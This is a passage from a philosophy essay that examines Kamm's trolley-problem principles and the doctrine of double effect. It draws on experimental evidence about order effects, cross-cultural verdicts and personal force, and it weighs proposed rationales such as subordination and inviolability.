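Other psychologists accept the pattern of verdicts but deny that a moral grammar produces it. Joshua Greene thinks emotion produces much of it. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that many of the patterns come from how people attribute causes and intentions in general. On their account, whether a harm is a means or a side effect affects what people think the agent intended, and this in turn affects their moral judgment. Mikhail also uses causes and intentions to build his trees, so the disagreement is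 partly about whether the mind needs special moral rules in addition to these general attributions.

That disagreement bears on whether the DDE matters morally. Cushman says most psychological theories treat it as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, and he thinks this may give philosophers some reason to doubt its moral significance. A rule could therefore be descriptively adequate and still result from something unrelated to morality.

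### Describing a principle and justifying it

Mikhail's approach answers part of the ad hoc charge, because researchers can test a proposed rule on thousands of people who have never heard of it.

The experiments help Kamm less than they help the approach in general. They support the DDE's distinction between means and side effects, but they don't test whether people care about the noncausal flip side or about whether a bomb kills directly. Kamm might reply that linguists, too, often start from their own sense of what is grammatical. But a linguist who finds that hardly any other speaker accepts her sentences has to conclude that she is describing her own idiolect. The same would apply to Kamm's verdict on the tree trolley. In a paper on moral learning, Greene (2017) raises a related worry, that theorists who try to fit unusual hypothetical cases face what he calls a problem of bad data.

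Kamm does not want this kind of defence. She told Voorhoeve about a session of her research seminar where Hauser reported that people from different cultures draw the same distinctions in trolley cases. One of his colleagues was delighted and asked what more she could need, but Kamm was worried. When she heard that children respond the same way, she wondered whether she was merely reporting an ingrained reaction from a primitive part of the organism. She imagined reptiles flicking their tails to turn a trolley onto one lizard rather than five, but refusing to push a lizard in front of it.

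Voorhoeve replied that we can still approve of an ingrained response on reflection. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours that have fed them before, and we might have a similar tendency without any reason to regret it. Kamm agreed that this was possible, but she wanted to know whether rational beings could *choose* to develop morality, and the fact that they did develop it doesn't answer that question.

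Her comparison of shared moral mistakes with the shared mistakes about probability that Kahneman and Tversky studied shows what is missing. In one of their best-known experiments, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who was concerned about social justice as a student. Most of them judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A descriptively adequate theory of how people judge probability has to include whatever rule leads them to this answer, but nobody would use it as a theory of what is probable.

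Mikhail's reply comes from Rawls. As Demont reports it, a principle gains some presumptive justification from being descriptively adequate and helping to explain how people acquire their moral sense, and more if one can prove that rational choosers would adopt it. But such a proof would count in favour of a principle even if nobody had ever followed it, so its force doesn't depend on the experiments. Without it, the argument rests on the presumption that people's shared judgments are roughly right, and the research on probability shows why we can't take this for granted. Demont adds that reflective equilibrium, as Mikhail understands it, is just the state in which principles and considered judgments coincide. Any "ought" in the result must therefore have been there from the start.

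Schwind is more sympathetic to Mikhail and uses his findings to support the moral theory of W. D. Ross, who relied on what thoughtful people believe. Yet Schwind accepts that anyone who relies on such beliefs needs a separate argument that they are a good guide to what is right. For example, people follow the contact principle, so a complete description of their operative principles must include it, along with the distinction between means and side effects. Yet some people disown the contact principle as soon as they notice it. They might be wrong to do so, but to find out we would have to ask why touching someone should matter, and we can't answer that by further surveying what people accept.

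## Are the verdicts stable enough to support a fine-grained principle?

Kamm adds a clause to her principle when she judges two cases differently and a simpler principle would treat them alike. A principle with many clauses therefore depends on many verdicts. Suppose a principle is fitted to twelve verdicts, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve are right is about 54 per cent. If each verdict has an 80 per cent chance of being right, it falls to about 7 per cent. If a principle depends on only two or three verdicts, each can be much less reliable with the same chance that all of them are right.

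### Where people agree

Hauser and colleagues found that about nine in ten people accept the bystander's act, and about as many reject the push in Footbridge. Otsuka also cites an online BBC poll in which about 77 per cent of 14,000 people said that one *should* turn the trolley, a stronger claim than that one may turn it.

Agreement on Loop is much weaker. 56 per cent accepted throwing the switch when the man's body would stop the train, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

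Verdicts can split almost evenly and still be stable, since half the public may firmly accept turning the trolley while the other half firmly rejects it. To test stability, researchers have to vary something irrelevant and see whether the answers change. The easiest thing to vary is the order in which people read the cases.

### Changing the order

Norcross has presented the Bystander and Transplant Cases to many hundreds of students. When he starts with Bystander, more than 95 per cent say that one may turn the trolley, and about 85 per cent then say that the surgeon may not operate. When he starts with Transplant, an even larger majority says that the surgeon may not operate, and a much smaller majority approves of turning the trolley.

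Psychologists have found the same pattern in controlled studies, and *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) reviews several of them. In one, by Lanteri and colleagues, 94 per cent of people accepted turning the trolley when they read that case first, compared with 78 per cent when they read Footbridge first. The order made almost no difference to Footbridge, where 46 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other accepted pushing the man. These figures also give reason to doubt the supposed consensus on Footbridge, since they are far higher than the 11 per cent who accepted the push in Hauser's survey.

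Wiegmann and colleagues noticed that the effect usually runs in one direction. Condemning one act makes people less willing to approve of the next, but approving of one doesn't make them more willing to approve of an act they would otherwise condemn. To test this, they gave 50 people in Göttingen a series of five cases in which a train threatens three workers. The cases ranged from pushing a man off a bridge to throwing a switch, each differing only slightly from its neighbours. Half the participants started with the push and half with the switch, and they rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that the agent should act.

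Pushing the man got an average rating of 2.16 in both groups, but throwing the switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. About seven in ten people agreed with throwing the switch if they considered it first, while about seven in ten disagreed if they started with the push and considered the switch last. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, only three accepted any of the later acts.

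The researchers suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who condemns the push may adopt a rule, such as "never kill an innocent person", and apply it to every later case. Alternatively, the push may provoke a strong emotion that carries over to later cases. If the first explanation is right, the participants are reasoning from case to case, much as Thomson did in 2008. But people who start with the switch could just as well reason towards accepting the push, and they rarely do. Their verdicts therefore depend on which case they saw first, which has no bearing on what the agent may do.

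The asymmetry gives some support to Thomson's reversal, because the verdict she gave up is the one that changes with the order of the cases. The verdict on Footbridge hardly changes with order, although Unger's extra options can shift it.

### Loop after Bystander, Loop after Footbridge

*Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people's verdicts on Loop depend on which case they read before it. Some participants first read the Bystander Case, and others first read a case in which the agent presses a button that moves a platform, carrying a bystander into the trolley's path. More people accepted turning the trolley in Loop when they had just read the Bystander Case. The paper concludes that intuitions about Loop don't have the evidential weight that philosophers have given them.

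Verdicts about Loop may be especially sensitive to the preceding case because Loop resembles both of the other cases. The agent redirects a trolley, as in the Bystander Case, and a person's body stops it, as in the platform case. The preceding case may draw attention to one of these resemblances.

Thomson introduced Loop in 1985 as the Bystander Case with a bit more track, and most philosophers have since encountered it that way. Otsuka wondered in 2008 whether this is the only reason most philosophers accept turning the trolley in Loop. He had given students the Footbridge Case and then his Loop-Bridge Case, in which the diverted trolley topples a man into its own path, before they had heard of the Bystander Case. Most of those who gave an opinion condemned the act in both cases, though the majority was smaller for Loop-Bridge.

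Otsuka repeated this conjecture in a comment on a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). Schwitzgebel replied that he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and had seen no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the view the author reaches. The conjecture remains unproven, but the experiment by Liao and colleagues makes it plausible. Its plausibility is awkward for anyone who treats Loop as a decisive counterexample to the DDE, and for Kamm, whose DTE was partly meant to accommodate the same verdict.

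### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of about the same size in philosophers as in the comparison groups, although one might expect people who think about such cases for a living to be steadier. Their second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), was a better test of whether expertise helps. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

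Each person rated the Bystander Case and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In the other case, the agent either pushed a man in front of a runaway boxcar or pulled a lever that dropped him there through a trap door. The table gives the percentage of people who gave both cases the same rating.

| Respondents | Other case | Bystander first | Bystander second |
|---|---|---|---|
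| Everyone | Push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone | Trap door | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics | Either | 26% | 56% |

Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues were no steadier than the rest, and neither were the 40 per cent who said they had held a stable opinion before taking part. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous guest post on a later study of moral philosophers, reports that other research has since confirmed these findings.

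The average rating of the Bystander Case was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 1 point. Averaged over both orders, the trap-door case was rated only 0.8 points worse than the Bystander Case. The trap-door agent uses a man as a means, while the bystander kills a man as a side effect, which is the difference that the DDE is about. The order of the two questions therefore affected ratings of the Bystander Case at least as much as that difference did.

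### Did the order also change their principles?

At the end of the 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had read the Bystander Case first, 62 per cent endorsed the DDE by answering "worse", compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Footbridge first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases, about moral luck, to encourage or discourage different verdicts on similar acts, endorsement was 70 per cent in one group and 28 per cent in the other. Among ethicists with PhDs, it was 62 and 29 per cent.

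Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers reach a verdict influenced by the order of the cases and then choose a principle to rationalise it. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the post, objected that many people think ethics *ought* to be done by drawing principles from one's verdicts. Schwitzgebel answered that the problem is what drives the verdicts. If a philosopher's principle depends on a factor she would dismiss as irrelevant, she hasn't been applying that principle consistently all along.

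But the effect on the DDE did not reappear in 2015. Among philosophers who had read the Bystander Case first, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62 per cent of those who had read it second. The margin of error is small enough to rule out a gap like the original one under the new conditions. However, the later questionnaire left out the moral luck cases, added questions about disease and nuclear accidents, and told half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers both took a version close to the original and did not already know about the research, which is too few for a proper comparison.

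Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find an effect on another principle. Of the philosophers who had read the trap-door case, 32 per cent said it is morally *better* to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than at a distance, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about the push. The two studies show that the order of the cases changes philosophers' verdicts, but they are much weaker evidence that it changes which general principles philosophers accept.

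### Other countries

If only people on English-language websites gave these verdicts, there would be little reason to think that a principle fitted to them describes morality in general. Awad and colleagues (2020) presented the Bystander, Loop and Footbridge Cases to people in 42 countries. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* reports that the three cases came in the same order in every cultural group when ranked by how many people would act, and that fewer people were willing to act when they had to kill the one person by force.

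The share of people who approve of acting at all varies more. Chinese respondents are less willing to intervene than Western ones, which the same paper traces to a bias towards doing nothing. To predict whom British and Chinese students would save, the researchers used American students' estimates of how much various people's lives were worth. The predictions for the Chinese students were accurate only once the model included a strong bias against intervening. The students were choosing between different kinds of people, such as a nun and a soldier, so the experiments don't show whether such a bias also explains national differences over Loop.

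A shared ranking of three cases is good evidence that people in many places respond to some difference between the cases, but it doesn't identify that difference. Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated some of Greene's experiments in many countries and found that using one's own muscles against the victim lowered approval in every cultural group. Outside the West, they could not establish whether this effect also depended on the harm being intended. So the feature with the strongest evidence of being universal is close to the one in the contact principle.

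### Is the instability serious?

Most order effects do not change the majority verdict. In the study by Lanteri and colleagues, 78 per cent of people still accepted turning the trolley after reading Footbridge, 16 percentage points fewer than in the other order. So at least 16 per cent of people would have answered differently in the other order, but the rest might not have. This is a fair defence of the Bystander verdict, but not of the Loop verdict, where far fewer people would have to change their minds to reverse the majority.

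In Hauser's survey, verdicts on using the man on the loop as a means and on hitting him as a side effect also differed by 16 points. Someone who calls an order effect of that size modest can't treat this difference as a major discovery about morality. Surveys can still detect the difference reliably, since researchers can randomise the order of the cases or, as Hauser and colleagues did, count only the first case each person reads.

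To test whether reflection reduces the influence of order, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine variants of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, but the order affected them just as much. A minute and a half is too short to test what years of work can do, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they would not expect Thomson herself to change her answers with the order, though they have found no level of expertise at which the effect shrinks.

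Another reply is to rely on judgments about what counts for or against an act, instead of verdicts on whether it is permissible. Philip Stratton-Lake, who defends the tradition of W. D. Ross, predicted that framing would not sway these judgments. He thought hardly anyone would deny that saving five people counts in favour of an act, whatever they had read before. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested this in several experiments, with mixed results. In one, 93 per cent of people agreed that saving the five was at least one moral reason to turn the trolley if they read that case first, but 75 per cent did if they had just read about pushing a man off a bridge. An earlier version with different wording found no significant effect of order.

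Andow thinks the results on balance put the burden of proof on those who call such judgments unreliable. Even if that is right, it helps Ross much more than Kamm, because a philosopher can agree that a death counts against an act and that five rescues count in its favour without knowing whether it matters that the death resulted from a mere means or from the noncausal flip side of the good.

### One careful judge

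Kamm prefers one person's analysis of her own judgments to any survey. In a passage Norcross quotes, she tells readers to consider their own judgments, to assume that some principle can account for all of them, and to "be prepared to be surprised at what this principle is".

This argument has some merit. A survey mostly records quick answers from people who will never think about the case again, while a careful judge can return to it for years and ask what produces her reaction. Kamm's advice to set principles aside and look at each case afresh is also a sensible precaution against the carry-over that Wiegmann and colleagues describe, if that carry-over comes from applying the rule from one case to the next.

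But order effects are very hard to detect by introspection. The philosophers who reported stable opinions were presumably sincere, but each of them saw the cases in only one order. Kamm can't read the Bystander Case for the first time again, this time after Footbridge, and compare her verdicts. A survey can make that comparison by presenting the cases to different people in different orders.

Kamm's method may even make the problem worse. She works through long series of cases that differ by one detail at a time. Wiegmann and colleagues arranged their cases the same way and found a larger shift than earlier studies had. They suspect the small steps caused it, because each case looked too much like the last to deserve a different answer, but they did not directly compare small steps with large ones. Kamm does give different answers to neighbouring cases, so she isn't simply repeating herself.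 But if her verdict on one case affects her verdict on the next, the twelve verdicts imagined at the start are not independent, and one early mistake could spread through the series.

### Which distinctions the verdicts can bear

The contrast between turning the trolley and pushing the man is stable enough to need explaining. It appears in large samples and many countries, and it usually persists when the cases are presented in a different order, though it shrinks. A principle that ignored it would have to dismiss many judgments as mistaken. But the two cases differ in several ways, so the contrast supports Kamm's account no more than it supports Thomson's old exemption for redirecting threats.

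The distinction between means and side effects has weaker support, since it makes a real but small difference to verdicts on average. That is enough to support the weaker version of the doctrine of double effect, but not a strict ban on using people.

The verdict on Loop should count little for or against a principle, whether that principle permits or forbids turning the trolley. People disagree about the case, their answers depend on what they have just read, and philosophers mostly encountered the cases in the order that favours turning the trolley.

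This is most damaging to clauses that depend on comparing Loop with a more complicated case, such as the clause that separates Loop from the Tractor Case, where the man's body would stop a second threat. To support that clause, we would need to be confident of both verdicts and of the difference between them. None of these experiments tests the Tractor Case, and the verdict on Loop is the least stable of those they do test. Her contrast of the Bystander Case and Lazy Susan with the Gas Case is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on Loop, but researchers would still have to vary the order of those cases to find out how firm the verdicts are.

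## Does a principle that fits the cases also need a rationale?

Suppose researchers tested the Bystander, Lazy Susan and Gas Cases in every order and found that nearly everyone agreed with Kamm. The PPH would then fit firm and widely shared verdicts. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, argues that even this would not be enough to justify accepting the PPH, because we can construct a gerrymandered theory to fit any pattern of intuitions, including a racist's. Psychologists have found that people favour those who share almost any trait with them once someone draws attention to it, even a tendency to overestimate the number of dots on a screen. A principle that told us to do more for people who share such a trait would probably fit our unreflective verdicts well, but we reject it because we can't believe that the trait matters.

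### Kamm's two stages

Kamm agrees that fitting the cases is not enough. She first looks for a principle that fits, and then asks whether it expresses "some plausible value or conception of the person or relations between persons". Brand-Ballard quotes this standard from *Intricate Ethics* and says that the book makes little progress in meeting it, finding only about fourteen relevant pages out of 520. Woollard thinks many readers would consider this rationale the most important part of the argument. She allows that Kamm could reply that there is no point in justifying a principle before we know it is the right one. That order is reasonable, but until the justification is given, the principle is supported almost entirely by its fit with the cases.

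Kamm gave Voorhoeve an example of the second stage. Suppose a principle says that a greater good may cause a lesser harm, but that the means to the good may not. Someone dies because five people are saved in both cases, so we need a reason why the difference matters. In *Morality, Mortality* she had answered that people matter in themselves, whereas a chain of events leading to a good matters only as a means. Setting a person's fate against the good of other people is therefore different from setting it against such a chain. She later asked of this answer, "What does this amount to?", but she thought the whole account would be very unsatisfying without something like it.

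### Brody's view

Kamm told Voorhoeve that Baruch Brody, a philosopher at Rice University, had told her she didn't need a deeper principle. He accepted her analysis of the cases, which is that the greater good leads to the lesser evil when we turn the trolley, and the lesser evil leads to the greater good when the surgeon operates. Brody thought these intuitions "wear it on their face that they are correct", and he was more confident of them than of any theory of the person that might underlie them. Kamm admitted that we may never be as confident of the theory as we are of the intuitions.

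Brody is right that justification has to stop somewhere. Brand-Ballard can explain why it is bad to lose a leg only by pointing to the pain and the loss of function, and he feels no need to say more. He also runs out of things to say about why it is wrong to push one bystander to save five, but in that case he feels that further justification is missing.

The more intricate parts of the PPH seem to need justifying too. Brody's formula doesn't cover the Gas Case, because there the gas causes both the good and the death, and the death neither leads to the good nor follows from it. To condemn the doctors, Kamm has to claim that a harm caused by a mere means is worse than a harm caused by the good itself or by something that has the good as its flip side. Metapsychology reports that Kagan, in his commentary in *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*, says it isn't at all obvious to him why that should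 matter morally. In the same book, Hurka objects that it is arbitrary for the PPH to let an army in a just war destroy a munitions factory if the exploding factory will kill the civilians nearby, but not if the bomb itself will. If philosophers who have studied the distinction closely can't see its importance, its correctness is not self-evident.

Voorhoeve gives another reason to look for a deeper rationale, because obeying a moral constraint can lead to great loss. Obeying the constraint in the Gas Case means that the doctors must let five patients die. We can judge whether a constraint justifies such a loss only if we know what value it expresses.

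### Substitution and subordination

Kamm's proposed rationale is that permissible harm *substitutes* one person for others, while impermissible harm *subordinates* one person to others. When the trolley turns, the one workman replaces the five as the person in danger. In Footbridge, the heavy man does more than take somebody's place. In a passage that Norcross quotes, Kamm says the position of someone harmed as a means "makes essential reference to his usefulness" in achieving a good for another person.

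In her 2013 lectures, Kamm emphasises that substitution and subordination are relations between the potential victims. The workman stands in the same relation to the five whether a driver or a passer-by turns the trolley. This helps explain why she thinks a driver is no freer than a bystander to topple a man off a bridge, even though the driver would otherwise kill five people himself. The rationale therefore supports a limit on the driver that Foot's distinction between killing and letting die leaves out.

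Norcross replies that the workman's position also makes essential reference to a good for others, because we may kill him only if doing so saves the five. Kamm can answer that this objection conflates justification with causation. The good of the five is part of the justification for turning the trolley, but the workman does nothing to bring it about, whereas the heavy man's body does.

Usefulness can't explain the Gas Case, however, because the patient who dies there is of no use to anyone. Nye makes the same point with another of Foot's cases, in which a rescuer can reach five drowning people in time only by driving over someone trapped in the road. Kamm therefore needs a second kind of subordination, in which we treat a person as less important than a *means* of helping others.

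She illustrates it with the Trolley Tool Case, where the trolley is heading for the life-saving tool. She argues that if we turned the trolley onto a person, the many whom the tool could save would be "transmitting their importance to the tool", and would have the power to make a thing count for more than a person. Norcross calls this confused. If the tool could only give people some enjoyment, we would turn the trolley onto an empty track to save it, but not onto a track with a man on it. So the man also affects what we should do about the tool, by giving us a reason to let it be destroyed, and the difference is that the many have more importance to transmit than he has.

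Nye has a better objection. Suppose you can pull either a drowning child or a syringe of serum out of the water, and the serum will save five others. Surely you may save the syringe, and nobody would say that you had elevated it above the child. You want it only because you care about the five. So it is not objectionable in itself for a thing to get its importance from the people who need it.

Kamm can reply that you let the child drown, whereas you would kill the man on the track. But then the difference between killing and letting die explains at least part of the contrast between the cases, and we also kill someone when we turn the trolley away from the five. Nye allows that if it is wrong to kill the man for some independent reason, we can say that doing so subordinates him. In that case, the subordination follows from the wrongness and can't explain it. The discussion of Kagan in the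 Metapsychology review ends with a similar question about why the causal relation between the victims should make something a case of subordination at all.

### Inviolability and saveability

Kamm thinks the wrongness of subordinating people reflects their *inviolability*. To have this status is to be someone whom it is wrong to harm in certain ways, even for a greater good. She developed this idea in response to the paradox of deontology. Suppose someone has maliciously sent a trolley towards five people, and you could prevent these five murders only by killing one other person. If you care about people's right not to be killed, why not minimise violations of it?

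Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel answered from the agent's point of view that if you killed the one, the violation would be yours. Kamm told Voorhoeve that she tested this answer by imagining that she had planted a bomb that would kill five people, and could now stop it only by killing somebody else. Killing him would reduce the number of people *she* killed, but it still seemed wrong. She therefore looked to the victims for an explanation. If it were permissible to kill one person to stop the murder of five, it would be permissible to use anybody in that way, including the five. If it is impermissible, then even if the five are murdered, they are still beings whom nobody may treat like that. Brand-Ballard sums up her view as preferring to be dead but inviolable rather than alive but violable.

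Woollard thinks this argument shows that a constraint based on the victim's status need not require us to minimise violations, but doesn't show that we have this status, or that having it is better than having some other one. Kagan pointed out that as people become more inviolable they also become less *saveable*, because others may do less to save them. Saveability seems to be a mark of status too, so it is unclear why the five should feel honoured by a rule that lets them die.

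Kamm answered that status belongs to a person as an individual, whereas the five would be saved only because there are five of them. Someone might give up a valuable jug to keep many knick-knacks, but that would not show he valued any one of them highly. To measure a person's saveability, she would ask how large a loss, short of death, we could impose on someone else to save that person alone. Voorhoeve objected that we can learn something about the value of each knick-knack from how many it takes to outweigh the jug. Likewise, a person whom we may kill to save two others seems more violable than one whom we may kill only to save more than twenty. Kamm doubted this, and mentioned Thomson's view that we should compare the right-holder's loss with each other person's loss, one at a time.

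Woollard constructs a rival principle, called Save, to meet Kamm's requirement. It forbids both killing people and letting them die, with two exceptions: when sparing them would be too demanding for the agent, and when every other course would result in the deaths of at least as many people of equal status. Save protects each person as an individual, and the number of lives matters only as an exception. Kamm can't object to that, since she also thinks that someone who must kill either one person or five should kill the one. Under Save, people are more saveable and less inviolable than under Kamm's principle. Kamm would have to show that protection from harm expresses a person's worth better than protection from avoidable death, and the logic of inviolability alone does not settle that.

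Inviolability also fails to explain why we may turn the trolley. Voorhoeve asked Kamm why, if inviolability is a mark of status, we shouldn't have even more of it by forbidding people to turn the trolley onto the one. Kamm replied that we do not construct morality, that we either have a status or we don't, and that the constraints come as "a package deal", like the rules of a grammar. But the conception of the person that the package is supposed to follow from is still missing. Kamm said that she must have this conception, because her intuitions express it, but that she had not yet articulated it.

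If the intuitions are the only evidence for the conception of the person, it can't yet give them independent support. Le Verrier also inferred his unseen planet from the data it was meant to explain, but astronomers could use his hypothesis to decide where to look. No one can use a conception of the person to predict anything about the next case until it has been articulated.

### The charge of fetishism

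Norcross suspects that there is no rationale to articulate. His main example is again the general whose grenade launches the missile, where the launcher's safety device determines whether the unconscious scientist's death is a means or a side effect. In another version, the blast shakes loose part of the roof, which falls on the scientist and kills him. The same people live and die in each version. Norcross asks how the mechanics of a trigger could matter to anyone concerned about people. He thinks nonconsequentialists are "fetishizing certain causal processes" and wrongly calling the result respect.

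Norcross admits that he has no conclusive argument, and the causal route to an outcome does sometimes matter. If your bicycle is in my shed, it makes a great difference whether you gave it to me or I stole it. But we can explain that difference, because you consented to the gift and not to the theft. Kamm needs an equally plain explanation of why the distinction between flip sides and mere means matters.

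Nye proposes a test of whether she has it. You can save five children from a trolley in either of two ways. You can move a piece of track out of the trolley's path, but the same piece will then connect another trolley to two children, Freddy and Suzy, which will kill them. Or you can press a button that moves two separate pieces of track, one to save the five and the other to connect a different trolley to a single child, Bugsy. If the flip side matters morally, it might be wrong to press the button but permissible to move the single piece. Nye thinks it would be preposterous to tell Freddy and Suzy's parents that the alternative would have "caused rather than constituted" the five's freedom from threats.

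Kamm does accept that a driver may have to kill two people by turning the trolley rather than drop one man in front of it. In that case, she could tell the parents that the driver could have saved their children only by using a man's body as a brake. She has nothing comparable to say about the two pieces of track. Nye notes that she might permit using the button by classing Bugsy's death as indirect, since a trolley that was already there would kill him. But then she would have to explain why it matters whether a harm is direct.

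### Quinn's rationale and Steinhoff's challenge

The older, simpler DDE might be easier to justify. Warren Quinn revised it to distinguish *direct* from *indirect* harmful agency. In direct agency, the agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something to further his purpose. In indirect agency, either he does not involve them in this way or their involvement isn't what harms them. This revision deals with Foot's cavers, who can claim that they did not intend their companion's death but can hardly deny that they meant to involve his body.

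Quinn's rationale concerns what the agent presumes about his victims. Anyone who knowingly harms people for the sake of a goal presumes that the harm matters less than the goal. Someone who harms by direct agency also presumes that his victims may be cast in a role that serves the goal. He sees them, in Quinn's words, as "material to be strategically shaped or framed by his agency". This is close to Kamm's idea that the heavy man's position refers to his usefulness, and it expresses a recognisable moral complaint. But Quinn's rationale doesn't explain what is wrong in the Gas Case, and Kamm would not let permissibility depend on what an agent presumes.

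The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff has examined Quinn's rationale and several others, and concludes that none works. Suppose a villain will kill ten children unless you slap the innocent man next to you. If you slap him, you use him as a means, but you need not think that he exists for your purposes. You can believe that he has a right not to be slapped and that the children's lives override it. In a second version, the villain demands only that you sweep your hand, which will hit the man as a side effect. You could regret both slaps equally and apologise for them in the same words. Steinhoff adds that counting presumptions begs the question, because an extra presumption makes an act worse only if using someone is an additional wrong, which is what Quinn had to show.

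Steinhoff's parking example is a more sensitive test than the slap, because saving ten lives would justify the slap even if using people were considerably harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. One driver shoves an unconscious person off a bridge so that the body will reserve a parking space below. Another shoves an unconscious person off because he wants to park where the person is lying. It is hard to believe that the second driver needs any less justification.

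Steinhoff also discusses a rationale that Alec Walen and Gerhard Øverland developed independently. If the workman were not on the side track, the bystander could save the five without harming anybody. His presence therefore makes things worse for them, and it may be fair for him to bear some of that burden. The heavy man on the bridge does not make things worse for the five, because without him nobody could save them at all. The idea is attractive, and unlike the idea of subordination, it can be tested on new cases without first deciding what is permissible. Imagine a switch that works only when someone is standing on the side track. The workman no longer makes things worse for the five, so the theory implies that turning the trolley is impermissible, just as pushing the heavy man is. Yet turning it still seems permissible. Øverland accepted the implication. Walen revised his theory, but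 Steinhoff argues that a similar case defeats the revision.

Steinhoff thinks philosophers should stop looking for a rationale unless we have independent reason to believe that the distinction matters. He says we don't, because pairs of cases that differ only in that distinction fail to produce the expected intuitions. That claim is too strong, since more people in Hauser's survey approved of Oscar's act than of Ned's, although the two looping cases were closely matched. Steinhoff's argument is also about the DDE and related principles, and he doesn't discuss substitution and subordination. The fact that several rationales have failed is some evidence that there isn't one, but it doesn't rule out a rationale that nobody has thought of.

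### Does the rationale predict the details?

If subordination explained the PPH, someone who understood subordination but had never seen the principle should be able to work out roughly what it permits.

| What the PPH implies | Does the idea of subordination imply it? |
|---|---|
| A surgeon may not take a man's organs to save five | Yes |
| Doctors may not use a gas that itself kills a bystander | Only if preferring a means to a person counts as subordination |
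| A bystander may turn the trolley | Only if it matters that the trolley hits the man and the switch does not |
| Doctors may use a harmless gas that moves deadly germs towards someone | No, it seems to imply the opposite |

The third row addresses an objection from Nye, who asks why we don't subordinate the workman to the switch, which is also a mere means of saving the five. Kamm can reply that the trolley kills him, not the switch. But this makes the verdict depend on whether a mere means kills directly, and Kamm concedes, as Woollard also notes, that she can't explain the importance of directness in terms of subordination. In a passage Nye quotes, she says that even when a means harms someone only indirectly, the greater good seems to elevate the use of that means above the importance of not harming a person. So the rationale supports the ban on using people, which many simpler theories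 share, but gives much less support to the clauses distinctive of the PPH.

In her 2013 lectures, Kamm called it only a "possible hypothesis" that relations of substitution and subordination supervene on the causal differences, meaning that the causal facts fix which relation holds. She didn't pursue the question further, but said that justifying action in the trolley cases requires finding "the deeper meaning of any PPH (this or another)". The words "this or another" are a problem for the rationale. Kamm had used the same contrast between substitution and subordination in 2007 to support the Doctrine of Productive Purity, and in 2013 she attached it to a version of the PPH that she was already repairing. If the contrast fits each of these principles equally well, we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

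## Do the causes of the intuitions discredit the principles?

Perhaps nobody has found a convincing rationale for the PPH because the verdicts it fits have little to do with morality. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, the psychologist Joshua Greene recalls an experiment in which people chose among identical items. They tended to pick the ones on the right but explained their choices by the items' supposed merits. A principle fitted to those explanations would have been a rationalization, however well it fitted. Greene thinks much nonconsequentialist philosophy is rationalization of this kind.

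Philosophers call such arguments debunking arguments. They combine a claim about what causes a belief with the claim that this kind of cause doesn't reliably lead to true beliefs on the subject. Unger's argument about irrelevant features had the same form. Psychologists can test the claim about causes, but the claim about reliability usually needs a moral argument.

### Up close and personal

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, traces Greene's argument to a 2001 study in which Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of people judging moral dilemmas. They proposed that fast emotional processes, which produce typical nonconsequentialist verdicts such as the one against pushing the man in Footbridge, compete with slower reasoning about costs and benefits, which produces typical consequentialist verdicts. Greene suggested that because our ancestors could harm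 each other only at close range, we may have evolved a strong reaction to hitting and pushing, but none to throwing switches.

The early version of the theory had serious problems. The researchers classed a dilemma as "personal" if the agent would seriously injure a particular person by creating a new threat. This wrongly groups Kamm's Lazy Susan Case with Footbridge, because the agent in Lazy Susan pushes a turntable into a bystander, an act Kamm accepts. Greene had called the criteria a "first cut", and later conceded that they were wrong. The reaction times also did not support the theory. People had seemed to take longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, but the difference disappeared once the researchers removed stories about acts that almost everyone instantly condemned. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene replied that a substantial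 body of other research still supported the theory.

### Muscles and trap doors

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues replaced the vague idea of personal harm with the precise idea of *personal force*. An agent uses personal force if his own muscles generate the force that acts directly on the victim, as when he pushes someone with his hands or a pole. Firing a gun doesn't count, because an explosion drives the bullet.

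The researchers approached people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one of four versions of Footbridge. Each person rated how morally acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

| How the man gets onto the track | Personal force | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes him by hand | Yes | 3.89 |
| The agent pushes him with a pole | Yes | 4.15 |
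| The agent opens a trap door with a switch beside him | No | 5.14 |
| The agent opens a trap door with a distant switch | No | 5.02 |

Touching the man or standing near him made no significant difference to people's judgments, but using personal force did. So the contact principle, which many people had stated and some had disowned, probably reflected a response to personal force rather than to contact.

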